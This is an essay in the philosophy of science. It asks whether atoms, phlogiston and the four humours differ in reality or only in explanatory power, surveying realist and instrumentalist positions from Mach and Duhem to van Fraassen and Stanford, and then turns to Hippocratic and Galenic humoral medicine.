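# Instrumentalism about scientific entities: whether atoms, phlogiston and humours differ in reality or only in explanatory power

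## What it would mean for atoms to be real and phlogiston not

Scientists explain much of what people can see in terms of things nobody can see, of which atoms are the most familiar. Chemists and physicists hold that ordinary matter consists of atoms, which join, separate and rearrange in chemical reactions. In the late nineteenth century, many physicists still doubted that atoms existed. Jean Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the constant jitter of fine particles in a liquid, later convinced most of the doubters.

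In the eighteenth century, Georg Ernst Stahl and his followers explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they believed wood, charcoal and metals all contain and give off when they burn. By 1800, Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things take up oxygen from the air had largely replaced theirs.

The theory of humours is much older than phlogiston theory. Physicians in the tradition of Hippocrates and Galen explained health by the balance of four bodily fluids: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. They believed that too much or too little of one made a person ill, and they bled patients, purged them or changed their diet to restore the balance.

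Most people would now say that atoms exist and phlogiston does not. A sceptic can reply that this goes beyond the evidence, because the only difference anyone has shown is that theories about atoms explain and predict more than theories about phlogiston did. Whether atoms differ from phlogiston and the humours in being real, or only in explanatory power, also matters outside chemistry, since some philosophers expect science to discard consciousness as it discarded phlogiston.

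Atoms and phlogiston are both *theoretical entities*, things that must exist if a certain theory is true but that nobody can observe with the unaided senses. They are also *posits*, things people assume exist because they help to explain something else. Some posits can later be observed, as when someone posits a mouse to explain nibbled cheese and scratching in the wall, and then sees it. The humours are a mixed case, because anyone can see blood, but no physician ever saw the balance of humours that was supposed to govern health.

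*Reference* is the relation between a word and the thing in the world that it picks out. People can refer to a thing without having a correct theory of it. English speakers in 1740 used the word "water" for H₂O without knowing its composition. Likewise, "atom" may refer to something even if early atomists were wrong about much of it, and "phlogiston" may refer to nothing, however useful the theory was.

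### What a realist is committed to

Scientific realism is the view that the success of our best theories gives good reason to believe that the theories are roughly true and that the entities they describe exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides this view into three commitments, one about the world, one about language and one about knowledge.

Realists hold that the world scientists investigate is mind-independent. They mean that it is not made of ideas, and also that what exists does not depend on what anyone knows, believes or could ever verify. Even a theory with excellent evidence might therefore be false. People may still sort things into kinds by convention, but the properties they sort by exist independently of that convention.

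Realists also read theories literally. They take a sentence about atoms to describe atoms, and to be true or false in the same way as a sentence about chairs.

Finally, realists hold that scientists have gained knowledge of unobservable things. Most are fallibilists, meaning they accept that any particular theory could turn out to be wrong, and they believe only mature theories that scientists did not devise just to fit known facts.

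Anyone who says that atoms and phlogiston differ only in explanatory power has to give up at least one of these commitments, and what the claim means depends on which. If they give up literal reading, "atoms exist" means only that atomic theory works (the translation reading). If they give up knowledge of the unobservable, atoms may well exist, but the theory's success never justifies belief in them (the agnostic reading). If they give up mind-independence, there is no fact about existence beyond usefulness (the usefulness reading).

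### Did phlogiston exist in 1770?

The case of phlogiston in 1770 helps to tell these apart. The theory was working well at the time. It gave a single explanation for burning, the change of heated metals into powder and the smelting of ores with charcoal, and Lavoisier had yet to publish a rival account. The ordinary view, which realists share, is that phlogiston did not exist then and does not exist now. Chemists were mistaken, and oxygen was already in the air, although none of them had a name for it.

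**The translation reading.** The logical positivists, a movement that began in Vienna and Berlin in the 1910s and 1920s, held something close to it. They did not deny that electrons exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism*, they took the statement to mean that the concept of an electron stands in definite logical relations to observable conditions. (Traditional instrumentalists went further and gave such statements no literal meaning at all, in which case the question about 1770 has no answer because it asks nothing.)

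If "phlogiston exists" means that the phlogiston theory works, then "works" should mean being correct about everything anyone could observe. On this definition phlogiston never existed, because the theory was always wrong about some things people could have observed. If "works" meant only fitting the observations chemists have made so far, "phlogiston exists" would have been true in 1770 and false now, which can't be right, because combustion itself hasn't changed.

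But the repaired standard also rules out the atoms of the nineteenth century. Physicists of that period needed vibrating atoms to explain the light that substances give off and rigid atoms to explain how substances take up heat, and no consistent model explained both. If existence requires a theory that is right about all observations, those atoms did not exist either, and the atoms of present physics are different entities with the same name. Hilary Putnam made this objection about electrons. J. J. Thomson, Niels Bohr and the quantum physicists of the 1920s had different theories, so on the positivists' account they were talking about different entities. It is more natural to say that they were making discoveries about the same one.

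The translation reading, which looks like the weakest of the three, also has a logical problem. Scientists routinely combine the theories they accept. Two theories can each be correct about everything observable and still contradict each other about what is hidden, so that their combination has false consequences. If saying that something exists only means that a theory works, two existence claims could be true separately but false together. Nobody has produced the translations, either. Rudolf Carnap worked on the problem from the 1930s to the 1950s and ended up with a much weaker account, in which a theoretical word gets its meaning from its logical role in the whole theory. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Realism* describes the literal reading as now common ground, even among opponents of realism.

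On the agnostic reading, "phlogiston exists" is meant literally, and whether it is true does not depend on the theory's success. The agnostic denies that success gives anyone enough reason to believe in unobservable entities. The best-known view of this kind is Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, which holds that accepting a theory requires belief only in its observable consequences. Much of the motivation for agnosticism comes from Larry Laudan's list of successful theories that scientists later discarded.

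In 1770, an agnostic chemist who used phlogiston theory but withheld belief in phlogiston would have made no mistake. The agnostic's position is more awkward today. An agnostic can say that phlogiston theory is false, since some of its observable consequences are false, but a false theory can still concern something real, as early theories of the electron did. Chemists say there is no phlogiston largely because they know that burning instead involves oxygen combining with the fuel, in ways nobody can see unaided. An agnostic who doesn't believe that account seems entitled to say only that there is no good reason to believe in phlogiston, and has to say something similar about atoms.

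On the usefulness reading, no fact beyond how well a posit serves could make it right or wrong. Someone who holds this view can still grant that talk of atoms does not translate into talk of observations. *Scientific Realism* describes a family of such views, which it calls "verificationist antirealism", on which what exists depends on what people can know to exist. W. V. Quine came close to the usefulness reading by a different route. He held that our evidence for molecules is of the same sort as our evidence for everyday bodies. In both cases, he thought, we posit objects that organise experience in a simple and predictive way, and to ask whether they are real is to ask whether they go on doing so.

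If to exist is to be useful at the time, phlogiston existed in 1770 and has since stopped existing. Defenders of this view can appeal instead to what investigators would accept under ideal conditions, with all the evidence in. On that standard, phlogiston never existed, and atoms exist if ideal investigators would keep them. Realists agree about both cases. They still differ from their opponents in allowing that a theory could pass every possible test and be false. That disagreement does not help the sceptic who says atoms and phlogiston differ only in explanatory power, because on this version they also differ in existence, in the only sense of "existence" the view allows. And if Quine is right that chairs are posits on the same footing as atoms, calling atoms "merely useful" does not distinguish them from chairs.

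Phlogiston in 1770 is a problem for realists too. They correctly say that it did not exist, but if a theory's success is good reason to believe in the entities it posits, a chemist of that year had good reason to believe in phlogiston. A fallibilist can accept one such case, but many would be a serious problem, so realists have tried to say more exactly what kind of success justifies belief.

### Explaining a known fact and predicting a new one

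The term "explanatory power" covers two different achievements. A theorist who already knows a fact can shape a theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. A theory predicts a fact when the fact follows from the theory without such shaping.

Accommodating known evidence can be very easy. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, gives the example of a creationist who believes that God made the world in 4004 BC and explains the fossil record by adding that God put bone-like objects and pretty pictures in the rocks. The amended doctrine entails the fossils we observe, but that is no reason to think better of it.

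*Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction seems to count for more than fitting known results. One person sees the results of 99 coin tosses, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results beforehand, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both have endorsed the same list, and it fits the same 99 tosses, but almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss, because getting 99 right in advance suggests a reliable method.

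Some philosophers have thought that the special weight given to successful predictions is an illusion. John Stuart Mill wrote that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" but should not impress scientific thinkers. John Maynard Keynes argued, more subtly, that people usually propose a hypothesis in advance of the evidence because they already have some other reason to believe it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, rather than the fact that it was proposed in advance.

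There is a case for Mill and Keynes's view that evidence can support a theory even if it was known beforehand. Karl Popper required a prediction to concern something not yet known, or even something people expected to be false. The standard problem for this rule is Mercury's orbit. The point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newtonian physics implies. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy for over fifty years when Albert Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. The new theory gave the correct figure, and physicists took this as strong support, although under Popper's rule it should not have counted as support at all.

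Worrall argues that whether a fact can test a theory depends on whether the theorist used it to build the theory, not on when the fact was discovered. He maintains that Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit in constructing relativity, so the old fact could test the new theory. A *use-novel prediction* is a correct consequence of a theory that the theorist did not use in building it, even if the fact was already known.

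Einstein did, however, know about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, and in 1913 he and Michele Besso had tried to derive it from an earlier version of the theory and got the wrong result. But a theorist can hope to explain a fact without using it to build the theory, and the equations of 1915 contained no adjustable number that Einstein could have set to match Mercury's orbit. *State of the field*, a review of the debate over novel prediction, reports that philosophers have often re-examined such episodes without agreeing on what the scientists involved thought of them.

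There are objections of principle too. Jarrett Leplin complained that a theorist's hopes and intentions should have no bearing on how good the theory is. Alan Musgrave pointed out that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, the same evidence might support it for one and not for the other. Others have observed that scientists build theories from data all the time, and quite properly. Worrall's own example of this last practice is the measurement of the wavelength of sodium light. Light passing through two slits makes a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If light consists of waves, then

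λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between the slits, D the distance from the slits to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next. A physicist measures the three distances and calculates λ. The data plainly support the resulting value, although the physicist used them to get it.

But they support it only for someone who already accepts that light is a wave. The calculation assumes this, so a single measurement of this kind cannot also be evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, the fossils support one version of the creationist's doctrine only for people who already believed the doctrine. I think this is the right place to draw the line, and it does not depend much on anyone's state of mind.

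The number of facts a theory explains is poor evidence that its entities exist, because a sufficiently flexible theory can be adjusted to fit almost any fact. Use-novel predictions, which concern facts that were not used to build the theory, are better evidence. A realist who accepts atoms but rejects phlogiston therefore has to examine whether phlogiston chemists made any such predictions, rather than assume they made none.

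### How philosophers divide

Most professional philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured scientific realism. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,689 who answered the question, 72.35% accepted or leaned towards realism, 15.04% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and 14.21% gave some other answer. The total slightly exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer. 71.52% chose only realism and 14.27% chose only anti-realism.

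The question offered only two labels, so it does not separate agnostics about atoms from people who think there is no fact to be agnostic about. In the same survey, 10.16% of 1,643 respondents accepted or leaned towards an epistemic theory of truth, which ties truth to what people could justifiably believe. That theory goes naturally with the usefulness reading, so the figure gives a rough idea of how common that reading is. Only 704 people answered the broader question of what existence claims amount to. Of these, 38.64% favoured "heavyweight" realism, 28.13% a "deflationary" realism that treats such claims as true but less weighty, and 11.93% anti-realism.

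Physicists also lean towards realism. *Physicists' views on scientific realism* (2024) surveyed 384 physicists and 151 philosophers, and found the physicists slightly more realist on average than the philosophers of science. The physicists fell into five groups. Three held some variety of realism, one seemed undecided or incoherent, and one was instrumentalist.

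## The case for treating theories as instruments

Instrumentalists hold that a theory is a tool for predicting and ordering observations, which people can use without believing in the hidden things it describes. They accept that science succeeds, but they have their own account of what that success is. One of the best-known accounts comes from Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher of the late nineteenth century.

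### Theories as a way of saving effort

In *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, an address he gave in Vienna in 1882, Mach argued that natural laws are only abridged descriptions that save people from having to repeat or memorise past experiences. For example, a body dropped from rest falls ½gt² metres in t seconds, where g is about 9.81. Anyone who knows this formula can work out that a stone falls 4.9 metres in one second and 19.6 metres in two, without needing a table of measurements.

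Mach gave the same account of objects. Sodium is a silvery metal that melts when heated, turns into a violet vapour at higher temperatures and then glows yellow. Chemists call it sodium throughout because the changes are continuous and the name is convenient. Mach thought the name stood for a group of sensations, as a merchant's label stands for the contents of a box, and that atoms were also labels. "The atom must remain a tool for representing phenomena," he said. He compared atoms to the short straight lines that a geometer divides a curve into and stops thinking about after finding the law of the curve. He and the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald were prominent opponents of belief in atoms.

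Economy is a virtue in a theory, but it doesn't account for everything the formula does. The formula also correctly gives the distance a stone falls in 2.37 seconds, which may never have been in anyone's table. It isn't obvious why a summary of past experience should be correct about new cases. Brevity can't be the reason, because many brief formulas fit the old data and then fail on new data.

And if tables and lumps of sodium are labels too, Mach's view, like Quine's, gives no reason to think atoms less real than tables.

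### Duhem's two parts of a theory

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist of the next generation, also thought that theories economise thought, but he recognised that most have two parts. The representative part classifies experimental laws, and the explanatory part is meant to uncover the hidden reality behind them.

*Anti-Scepticism and Epistemic Humility in Pierre Duhem's Philosophy of Science* (Gueguen and Psillos 2017) describes how Duhem thought physicists should build the representative part. People can tell that one body is as warm as another, or warmer. Physicists assign equal numbers to equally warm bodies and higher numbers to warmer ones, which lets them define temperature without any opinion about what heat is. They then connect such quantities by mathematical laws, derive consequences and compare these with experiment. Duhem likened the result to a heap of documents that someone has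 put in order, so that a person can find the one they need although the documents themselves haven't changed.

He distrusted explanations because they restrict what a physicist will consider. The followers of René Descartes accepted only explanations in terms of the size, shape and motion of particles that push one another. Christiaan Huygens, one of the ablest, explained weight by matter swirling rapidly around the Earth. After reading Isaac Newton's *Principia*, he admitted that the idea of these vortices had kept him from considering that gravity might reach from the Sun to the planets. Newton had made more progress by stating the law of attraction and leaving its cause open.

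Duhem's other argument came from the history of optics. When light passes from air into water it bends, and Descartes stated the law that governs the bending:

sin i / sin r = constant

where i is the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r is the same angle for the ray in the water. Descartes explained the bending by pressure in a subtle matter that penetrates all bodies, and he thought this explanation required light to travel at infinite speed. Ole Rømer's observations later showed that the speed is finite. Physicists gave up the explanation, but the law is still in their textbooks. Duhem thought this was typical. Explanations come and go, he believed, while each theory hands on its classification to the next like a torch in a relay race. (Henri Poincaré made a similar claim about the relations between things.)

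But it is easy to divide a theory into parts once everyone knows which parts survived. If "representative" just means "whatever later physicists kept", Duhem's claim is true by definition. He therefore needed to show that the explanatory part of a theory contributes nothing to its correct predictions. His example was Iceland spar, a crystal that splits light so that a line seen through it appears double. Huygens extended the law of refraction to cover this effect, and Duhem held that Huygens's idea of light as a wave had contributed nothing. Gueguen and Psillos reply that Huygens reached his result by supposing that two kinds of wave spread through the crystal, one spherical and the other ellipsoidal. Without waves, he would have had no reason to think of an ellipsoid. Duhem chose this example himself, so its failure is a serious problem for his division.

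He was only partly an instrumentalist, because he believed that as theories become more unified and predict new facts, their classifications increasingly correspond to "real affinities among the things themselves". Anyone who accepts this treats a theory's success as a sign that the theory is more than convenient.

### Craig's theorem: a theory with the hidden part removed

Some instrumentalists have gone further than Duhem and denied that atoms exist. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger argued in 1911 that matter does not consist of atoms but that scientists should treat it as if it did. Psillos (2022), in *Re-inflating the Realism-Instrumentalism Controversy*, finds a tension in denying that atoms exist if scientists cannot predict what they will observe without positing them. Hilary Putnam made the same point by asking what reason anyone could want for believing a theory beyond the reasons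 for accepting it in scientific work.

The tension would disappear if scientists could make all the same predictions without mentioning hidden things. The logician William Craig proved a result in his doctoral thesis of 1951 that seemed to show they can. A toy theory makes it easier to follow. Suppose someone explains static electricity by an invisible fluid, and holds that:

- anything rubbed with wool gains the fluid;
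- anything with the fluid attracts scraps of paper;
- anything with the fluid crackles at a touch.

Ketland, in *Craig’s Theorem*, gives a short proof of the general result. Applied to the toy theory, it goes like this.

1. Divide the vocabulary. "Rubbed", "attracts paper" and "crackles" are observational words, and "fluid" is a theoretical one.
2. Program a machine to print all the consequences of the theory, one after another. The list never ends, because logic allows endless variations on any statement, but every consequence appears on it sooner or later.
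3. Strike out every sentence that contains "fluid". The remaining list might begin with "Anything rubbed attracts paper", then "Anything rubbed crackles", then "Anything that never crackles is unrubbed".
4. Turn the remaining list into axioms, the starting assumptions of a new theory. For this there has to be a mechanical test of whether a given sentence is an axiom, and the list alone does not provide one. If a sentence has not appeared after a million lines, it may still appear later. Craig's trick is to write the first sentence once, the second twice, the third three times, and so on, joining the copies with "and".

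Repeating a sentence does not change its meaning, but the number of copies gives its line in the list. "Anything rubbed crackles, and anything rubbed crackles" contains two copies, so we compare the repeated sentence with the second line. They match, so the whole sentence is an axiom. The new theory has all the observable consequences of the old one and does not mention the fluid.

With a theory this small, anyone could have written down the two useful sentences directly. Craig's method matters because it works for any theory that can be stated in standard logic with clearly specified axioms, provided its vocabulary divides in this way. It would work for a theory of atoms as well as for a theory of phlogiston.

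In his 1958 essay *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel discussed an argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary. Science has no use for the terms if they don't help to connect observations, and if they do help, scientists could state the connections directly and leave the terms out.

There are good reasons to resist this conclusion. The new theory usually has infinitely many axioms, however simple the original was. Nelson Goodman, who was unsympathetic to realism, objected in 1957 that a system that gives every theorem its own axiom does not unify them. This should trouble instrumentalists in particular, since Mach valued theories for their economy and Craig's replacement has none. The replacement is also no use for discovery, because the machine in step 2 works from the fluid theory, so someone has to think of the fluid first. Ketland calls the replacement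 parasitic on the original theory for this reason, and reports that the method has found few adherents.

Putnam thought the argument was wrong about what scientists want. He said they use words like "virus" and "electron" because they want to talk about viruses and electrons, and that predicting observations is only one of their aims. This is probably true of most scientists, but an instrumentalist can reply that wanting to know about things they can't observe does not make that knowledge possible.

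A stronger objection concerns inductive reasoning, in which evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Hempel argued that theoretical terms might be necessary for such reasoning even if deduction can do without them. Suppose someone finds an amber bead in a drawer, doesn't know whether anyone has rubbed it, and sees that it attracts paper. A believer in the fluid has some reason to think the bead contains it, and so to expect a crackle. The purged theory links rubbing with attraction and rubbing with crackling, but no sentence in it lets us infer crackling from attraction.

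An instrumentalist could answer that people have often seen the two together, and that ordinary experience is enough. Putnam's uranium example rebuts this reply. In it, people have put two rocks together many times without incident, so past experience suggests that nothing will happen if someone slams them together very fast. But atomic theory implies that they will explode if they are the right kind of uranium and together exceed a certain mass. Psillos explains that the explosion is very improbable given the observations alone, and much more probable given the observations together with the theory.

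If atomic theory strictly implies the explosion in observational terms, then Craig's replacement does too. But the replacement gives no reason to believe that prediction. The evidence for atomic theory comes from quite different experiments, which are relevant to the rocks only because one theory about hidden nuclei covers both. In a bare list of observable consequences, evidence for one item is not evidence for another. Craig's theorem therefore does not show that scientists can do without theoretical entities, at least while they are still deciding what to expect.

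### Van Fraassen's agnosticism

Van Fraassen, the constructive empiricist, also rejected Craig's method. It classifies words as observational or theoretical, but he thought the distinction should be between observable and unobservable things. "Red" is an observational word if any word is, but people also talk about red blood cells, which are too small to see with the naked eye. A theory could therefore lose all its theoretical vocabulary and still describe unobservable things.

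His own proposal, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), leaves the theory as it is and limits what people need to believe. A theory is *empirically adequate* if everything it implies about observable things is true, including past and future things that nobody ever observes. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A constructive empiricist can use atomic theory to design experiments and, because the theory as a whole has a good record, to predict that the uranium will explode. They don't have to call atoms fictions, as Vaihinger did.

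The proposal distinguishes what people can observe from what they cannot. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if a person at the right place and time could perceive it unaided. The moons of Jupiter are observable, although people on Earth need a telescope to see them, because an astronaut could go and look. Dinosaurs are observable because anyone alive at the time could have seen one. Atoms are unobservable because no one could perceive them unaided from any position.

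Grover Maxwell argued in 1962 that no line separates seeing things from inferring them. People look through windows, spectacles, binoculars, weak microscopes and then powerful ones, and there is no clear point in this series where they stop seeing and start inferring. If someone sees a hair through a magnifying glass, it seems arbitrary to deny that a biologist sees a bacterium through a microscope.

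Van Fraassen accepts that the boundary between observable and unobservable things is vague, but so is the boundary between bald people and everyone else, and some people are still clearly bald. Likewise, a table is clearly observable and an electron clearly isn't. He also thinks microscopes differ from telescopes, because we could in principle travel to what a telescope shows, but nobody can shrink to the size of a bacterium and check. He later compared microscope images with rainbows, which everyone can see and a camera can record, even though there is no coloured arch in the sky.

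This reply shows that there is a distinction. Whether it should determine what we believe is harder to settle, because the limits of human eyesight are an accident of biology and seem to have no bearing on what exists. Van Fraassen agrees that they have none, but he argues that someone who moves from "empirically adequate" to "true" takes on an extra risk of error, and that no observation could ever show whether the extra belief was correct. Realists answer that he takes a similar risk, since nobody has observed everything that an empirically adequate theory must be right about. He can admit this and still decline to take a larger risk.

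But van Fraassen also says that evidence does not dictate the choice. So he has shown at most that people may reasonably withhold belief in atoms. That is much weaker than the claim that atoms differ from phlogiston only in explanatory power.

### Whether realists and instrumentalists still disagree

Each of these refinements gave up something earlier instrumentalists had held, which led some philosophers to ask whether anything was left to argue about. Ernest Nagel thought in 1961 that the dispute was about "preferred modes of speech". "All metals expand when heated" can serve as a premise in an argument or as a rule for inferring "this expands" from "this is metal" and "someone is heating it". Since both uses lead to the same conclusions, Nagel saw only a verbal difference between calling a theory true and calling it a satisfactory rule.

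Wilfrid Sellars objected that a satisfactory rule must lead from truths to truths, and that the obvious explanation of why this rule does so is that metals do expand when heated. Rudolf Carnap agreed with Nagel in 1966, on the condition that instrumentalists stop saying that atoms do not really exist. Most realists would have been content with that concession.

Stein (1989), in *Yes, but... Some Skeptical Remarks on Realism and Anti-Realism*, argued more carefully for the same conclusion. He began by asking what theories are instruments for. Physics students sometimes say that a theory is only a device for calculating the results of experiments. Stein had heard the physicist Eugene Wigner reply that people also use quantum theory to calculate the density of aluminium. A sophisticated instrumentalist should therefore say that theories represent all the phenomena of nature and also guide the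 search for better theories.

Stein then asked what more a realist could want. The usual answer is that the theory should be true and its terms should refer to real things. If a theory could represent every phenomenon correctly and still lack this truth and reference, nobody could ever find out whether it lacked them. If the answer means only that "electron" refers to electrons, an instrumentalist can agree, because a statement about what words refer to is itself a piece of theory and can be a useful instrument. Either way, he concluded, there is "no difference that makes a difference".

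Stein's comparison of atoms with the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed to fill space and carry light, bears directly on atoms and phlogiston. He points out that nothing has all the properties that physicists of that century gave to either atoms or the ether, and that important parts of both theories are correct. Ordinary bodies exchange momentum with the electromagnetic field, for instance, much as ether theorists thought they exchanged it with the ether. Philosophers commonly say that atoms exist and the ether does not, but Stein suspects that people make an exception of atoms mainly because textbooks still use the word "atom".

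This is a good reason not to infer that an entity exists just because its name is still in use. It doesn't follow that every discarded entity has as strong a claim to existence as the ether, because some theories turned out to be more correct than others.

Psillos argues that Stein's reconciliation works only if one side gives up its position. Realists also want theories to represent phenomena correctly, but they think this involves identifying the phenomena's causes, many of which are unobservable. If Stein's instrumentalist accepts this, they have become a realist, and if they insist that everything beyond the observable is fiction, the two sides still disagree.

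He considers a possible middle position that uses a device from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The toy theory about rubbing becomes "There is some property that things gain when someone rubs them with wool, and anything with that property attracts paper and crackles." This sentence doesn't use the word "fluid", but anyone who asserts it still claims that something is there. Carnap once associated this device with instrumentalism, but admitted in a 1967 letter that he had been wrong.

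Kyle Stanford's position is harder to classify. He is known for arguing that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. But in 2015 he wrote that "atoms exist" is probably true, and that a critic of realism need not deny that atoms or genes exist. He disagrees with realists about how much science will change. He expects later theories to differ from present ones as profoundly as present ones differ from past ones, whereas realists expect scientists to add to the central claims of today's best theories without overturning them. He also thinks nobody can say in advance which entities later theories will retain.

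Psillos calls this "wait-and-see instrumentalism", borrowing a phrase from John Earman, and finds it nearly identical to a very cautious realism. Wait-and-see instrumentalists use scientific evidence to decide which hidden things exist, whereas traditional instrumentalists ruled them all out in advance. Psillos also doubts that the history of science will settle the rest of the dispute, since people will always be able to point to both continuity and upheaval in it.

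He seems right that the views are rivals when instrumentalists deny that hidden things exist or refuse on principle to believe in them. Stanford does neither, so his position doesn't support scepticism about atoms. To think that atoms probably exist and phlogiston does not is to accept that they differ in more than explanatory power.

### What would you do differently?

Instrumentalists also have a more practical challenge for the realist. Suppose a model predicts everything correctly. If you would act the same way even if the objects in it did not exist, it is hard to see why anyone should care whether they do.

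One natural answer is that belief affects research. Poincaré regarded the ether as a fiction, so he did not take very seriously the idea that charged particles exchange momentum with it. That idea turned out to be close to the truth. But Stein, who tells the story, thinks Poincaré was a poor instrumentalist, because an instrumentalist has no grounds for treating particles as more real than the ether. Someone who took every part of a successful theory equally seriously as a guide to research would have avoided the mistake without any opinion about what exists.

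Other cases are harder for the instrumentalist. *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, an online essay, considers a photon, a particle of light, that has travelled too far away for anyone to interact with it again. The essay argues that evidence for the laws of physics is also evidence that the photon still exists, because the laws imply that it does. Nothing practical depends on one photon, but anyone deciding whether to launch a ship full of people on an equally long journey should care a great deal whether they would still exist once out of reach. No future observation on Earth would depend on the answer. So existence can make a difference to what someone ought to do even when it makes none to what they will observe. Nobody has obligations to atoms, which may be why the practical challenge seems so strong in their case.

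Realists can ask in return whether things come into existence and vanish as scientists change their models, which is the same problem as with phlogiston in 1770. An instrumentalist who does not want to appeal to ideal investigators can avoid this problem by dropping the word "exists" and saying only that one model predicts better than another.

Instrumentalists need a way to talk about failed predictions, in which a model leads people to expect one thing and another happens. Realists say that something other than the model determined the result, and they call it reality. Instrumentalists can decline to posit any such thing and point out that realists do not explain where reality comes from either.

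This position is consistent, but it does not support the claim that atoms and phlogiston differ only in explanatory power. That claim implies that they do not differ in whether they exist, and someone who has given up making claims about existence cannot consistently say that.

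## The four humours: a theory that could explain almost any illness

Physicians explained health and illness by the four humours from the fifth century BC until the nineteenth century AD. If long practical use were evidence that an entity exists, the case for humours would be stronger than the case for atoms. The best-known version comes from *Nature of Man*, a Greek treatise of the late fifth century BC. The treatise belongs to the Hippocratic Corpus, a collection of more than sixty medical works by various authors that later readers attributed to Hippocrates.

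### Four fluids and their qualities

The Hippocratic treatise *On the Nature of Man* holds that health depends on how much of each humour a person has and how well the four are mixed. It also holds that when a humour separates from the rest and collects in one part of the body, it harms both that part and the part it has left.

Each humour has two of four basic qualities (hot or cold, and wet or dry) and increases in the season that shares them.

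| Humour | Qualities | Season | Nearest fluid in modern medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | hot and wet | spring | blood |
| Yellow bile | hot and dry | summer | bile, which the liver makes |
| Black bile | cold and dry | autumn | none |
| Phlegm | cold and wet | winter | mucus |

The author's evidence was mostly the fluids that people discharged. Noses run in winter, so he thought phlegm must increase then. He also cited patients who had died from too strong a purge. Those who had taken a drug to draw out bile vomited bile first, then phlegm, then black bile and finally blood. He took this to refute rivals who thought that humans consist of only one humour.

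No fluid in the body matches black bile, but physicians had seen black vomit and stools. Fukushima's *The Emergence of Black Bile in Humoral Theory* collects Hippocratic case notes that mention them. A doctor today would suspect bleeding in the stomach or gut, because blood darkens as it is digested. Hektoen International, a journal of medical history, reports another idea, that the four humours correspond to what people see in drawn blood: yellow serum, pale fibrin, a dark clot and red fluid. Either way, "black bile" does not refer to a separate fluid that helps govern health.

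Observation did not settle the number of humours either. Fukushima points out that this set of four appears in only one work of the Hippocratic Corpus. Another work lists blood, phlegm, bile and water, and several list only bile and phlegm. The set in *Nature of Man* became standard largely because Galen, a Greek physician who worked in Rome in the second century AD, believed the treatise contained Hippocrates' own doctrine.

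### A fever, from the first shiver to the outcome

Suppose a man of thirty falls ill in October. He shivers, runs a fever, sweats and recovers, and three days later the attack returns. Greek physicians called this a quartan fever, because they counted the day of the first attack as day one and the next attack came on day four. In a tertian fever, the attacks came every other day.

According to *Nature of Man*, most fevers come from bile, and the rhythm of a fever shows how much bile is involved. The purest and most plentiful bile causes a continuous fever, which is soon over. Progressively smaller amounts cause daily and tertian fevers, which last longer because the body has time to cool between attacks. A quartan fever involves the least of the bile that causes heat, but it also involves black bile, the stickiest humour, so it is the hardest to get rid of. The diagnosis suits this patient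 well, since black bile is strongest in autumn and between the ages of twenty-five and forty-five.

Galen added an account of what happens inside the patient. According to *Pyrexia*, an address on the history of fever, he attributed the heat of a fever to putrid humours. The body had to "concoct" the harmful matter, a process rather like cooking, before it could expel it.

The physician then treats the illness with its opposite. If the patient has too much of a humour, the physician removes the excess. *Myths and Modern Therapeutics* lists the usual methods: emetics for yellow bile and phlegm, laxatives for black bile, and leeches or a cut vein for blood. This patient would probably get a laxative and a warm, moist diet, adjusted to his age and build.

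A physician who blames a patient's fever on black bile can explain any outcome. If the patient recovers, his body has concocted the black bile and expelled it. If the fever drags on, the explanation is that black bile causes long fevers. If he dies, there was too much black bile, the physician purged him too late, or he also had another illness.

Two neighbouring case notes in the Hippocratic *Epidemics* show how easily the theory could explain either recovery or death. One patient had a violent nosebleed on the fifth day of his fever, sweated and recovered. The other, Erasinus, became delirious. In the translation in *The Writings of Hippocrates and Galen*, he was calm on the fifth morning, raving before noon and dead by about sunset, and his urine had stopped. The notes do not explain the difference, but a humoral physician could say that the first man had discharged his excess humours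 and Erasinus had not. If the man with the nosebleed had died, the physician could have said that he lost too much blood, since *Nature of Man* also warns that excessive emptying causes pain.

Physicians could extend the scheme almost without limit. *The History of Medicine from Its Origin until the Nineteenth Century* describes how a humour could go wrong in quantity, quality or the way it mixed with others. In this theory, phlegm caused watery swellings, black bile caused cancer and overheated blood caused carbuncles. Blood mixed with bile caused conditions midway between the disorders of each. Drugs were also classed as hot, cold, wet or dry, so a diagnosis usually suggested a remedy.

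But other theories could explain the same fevers. Jan Baptist van Helmont, a seventeenth-century physician, believed that a spirit called the Archeus governed the body. *Medical History from the Earliest Times* recounts his view that fever is the Archeus's angry effort to throw off an irritant, and that the attacks pause while it gets its breath back. This explains the gaps between attacks about as well as black bile does. The gaps don't give either explanation much support, because both theorists already knew about them.

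### What humoral physicians could do

Humoral physicians' most impressive skill was prognosis. "Explore Galen's *Prognosis*" tells the story of Eudemus, a philosopher of sixty-three who developed a fever in Rome in the winter of 162. The best doctors in the city prescribed a drug. Galen told Eudemus privately that it would not work, and another attack followed. After examining the patient's urine, Galen predicted a further attack, which also came. He correctly predicted the timing of three attacks and their remission, and when the other doctors had given up hope, he said Eudemus would recover. The case made Galen famous, and one prominent doctor accused him of magic.

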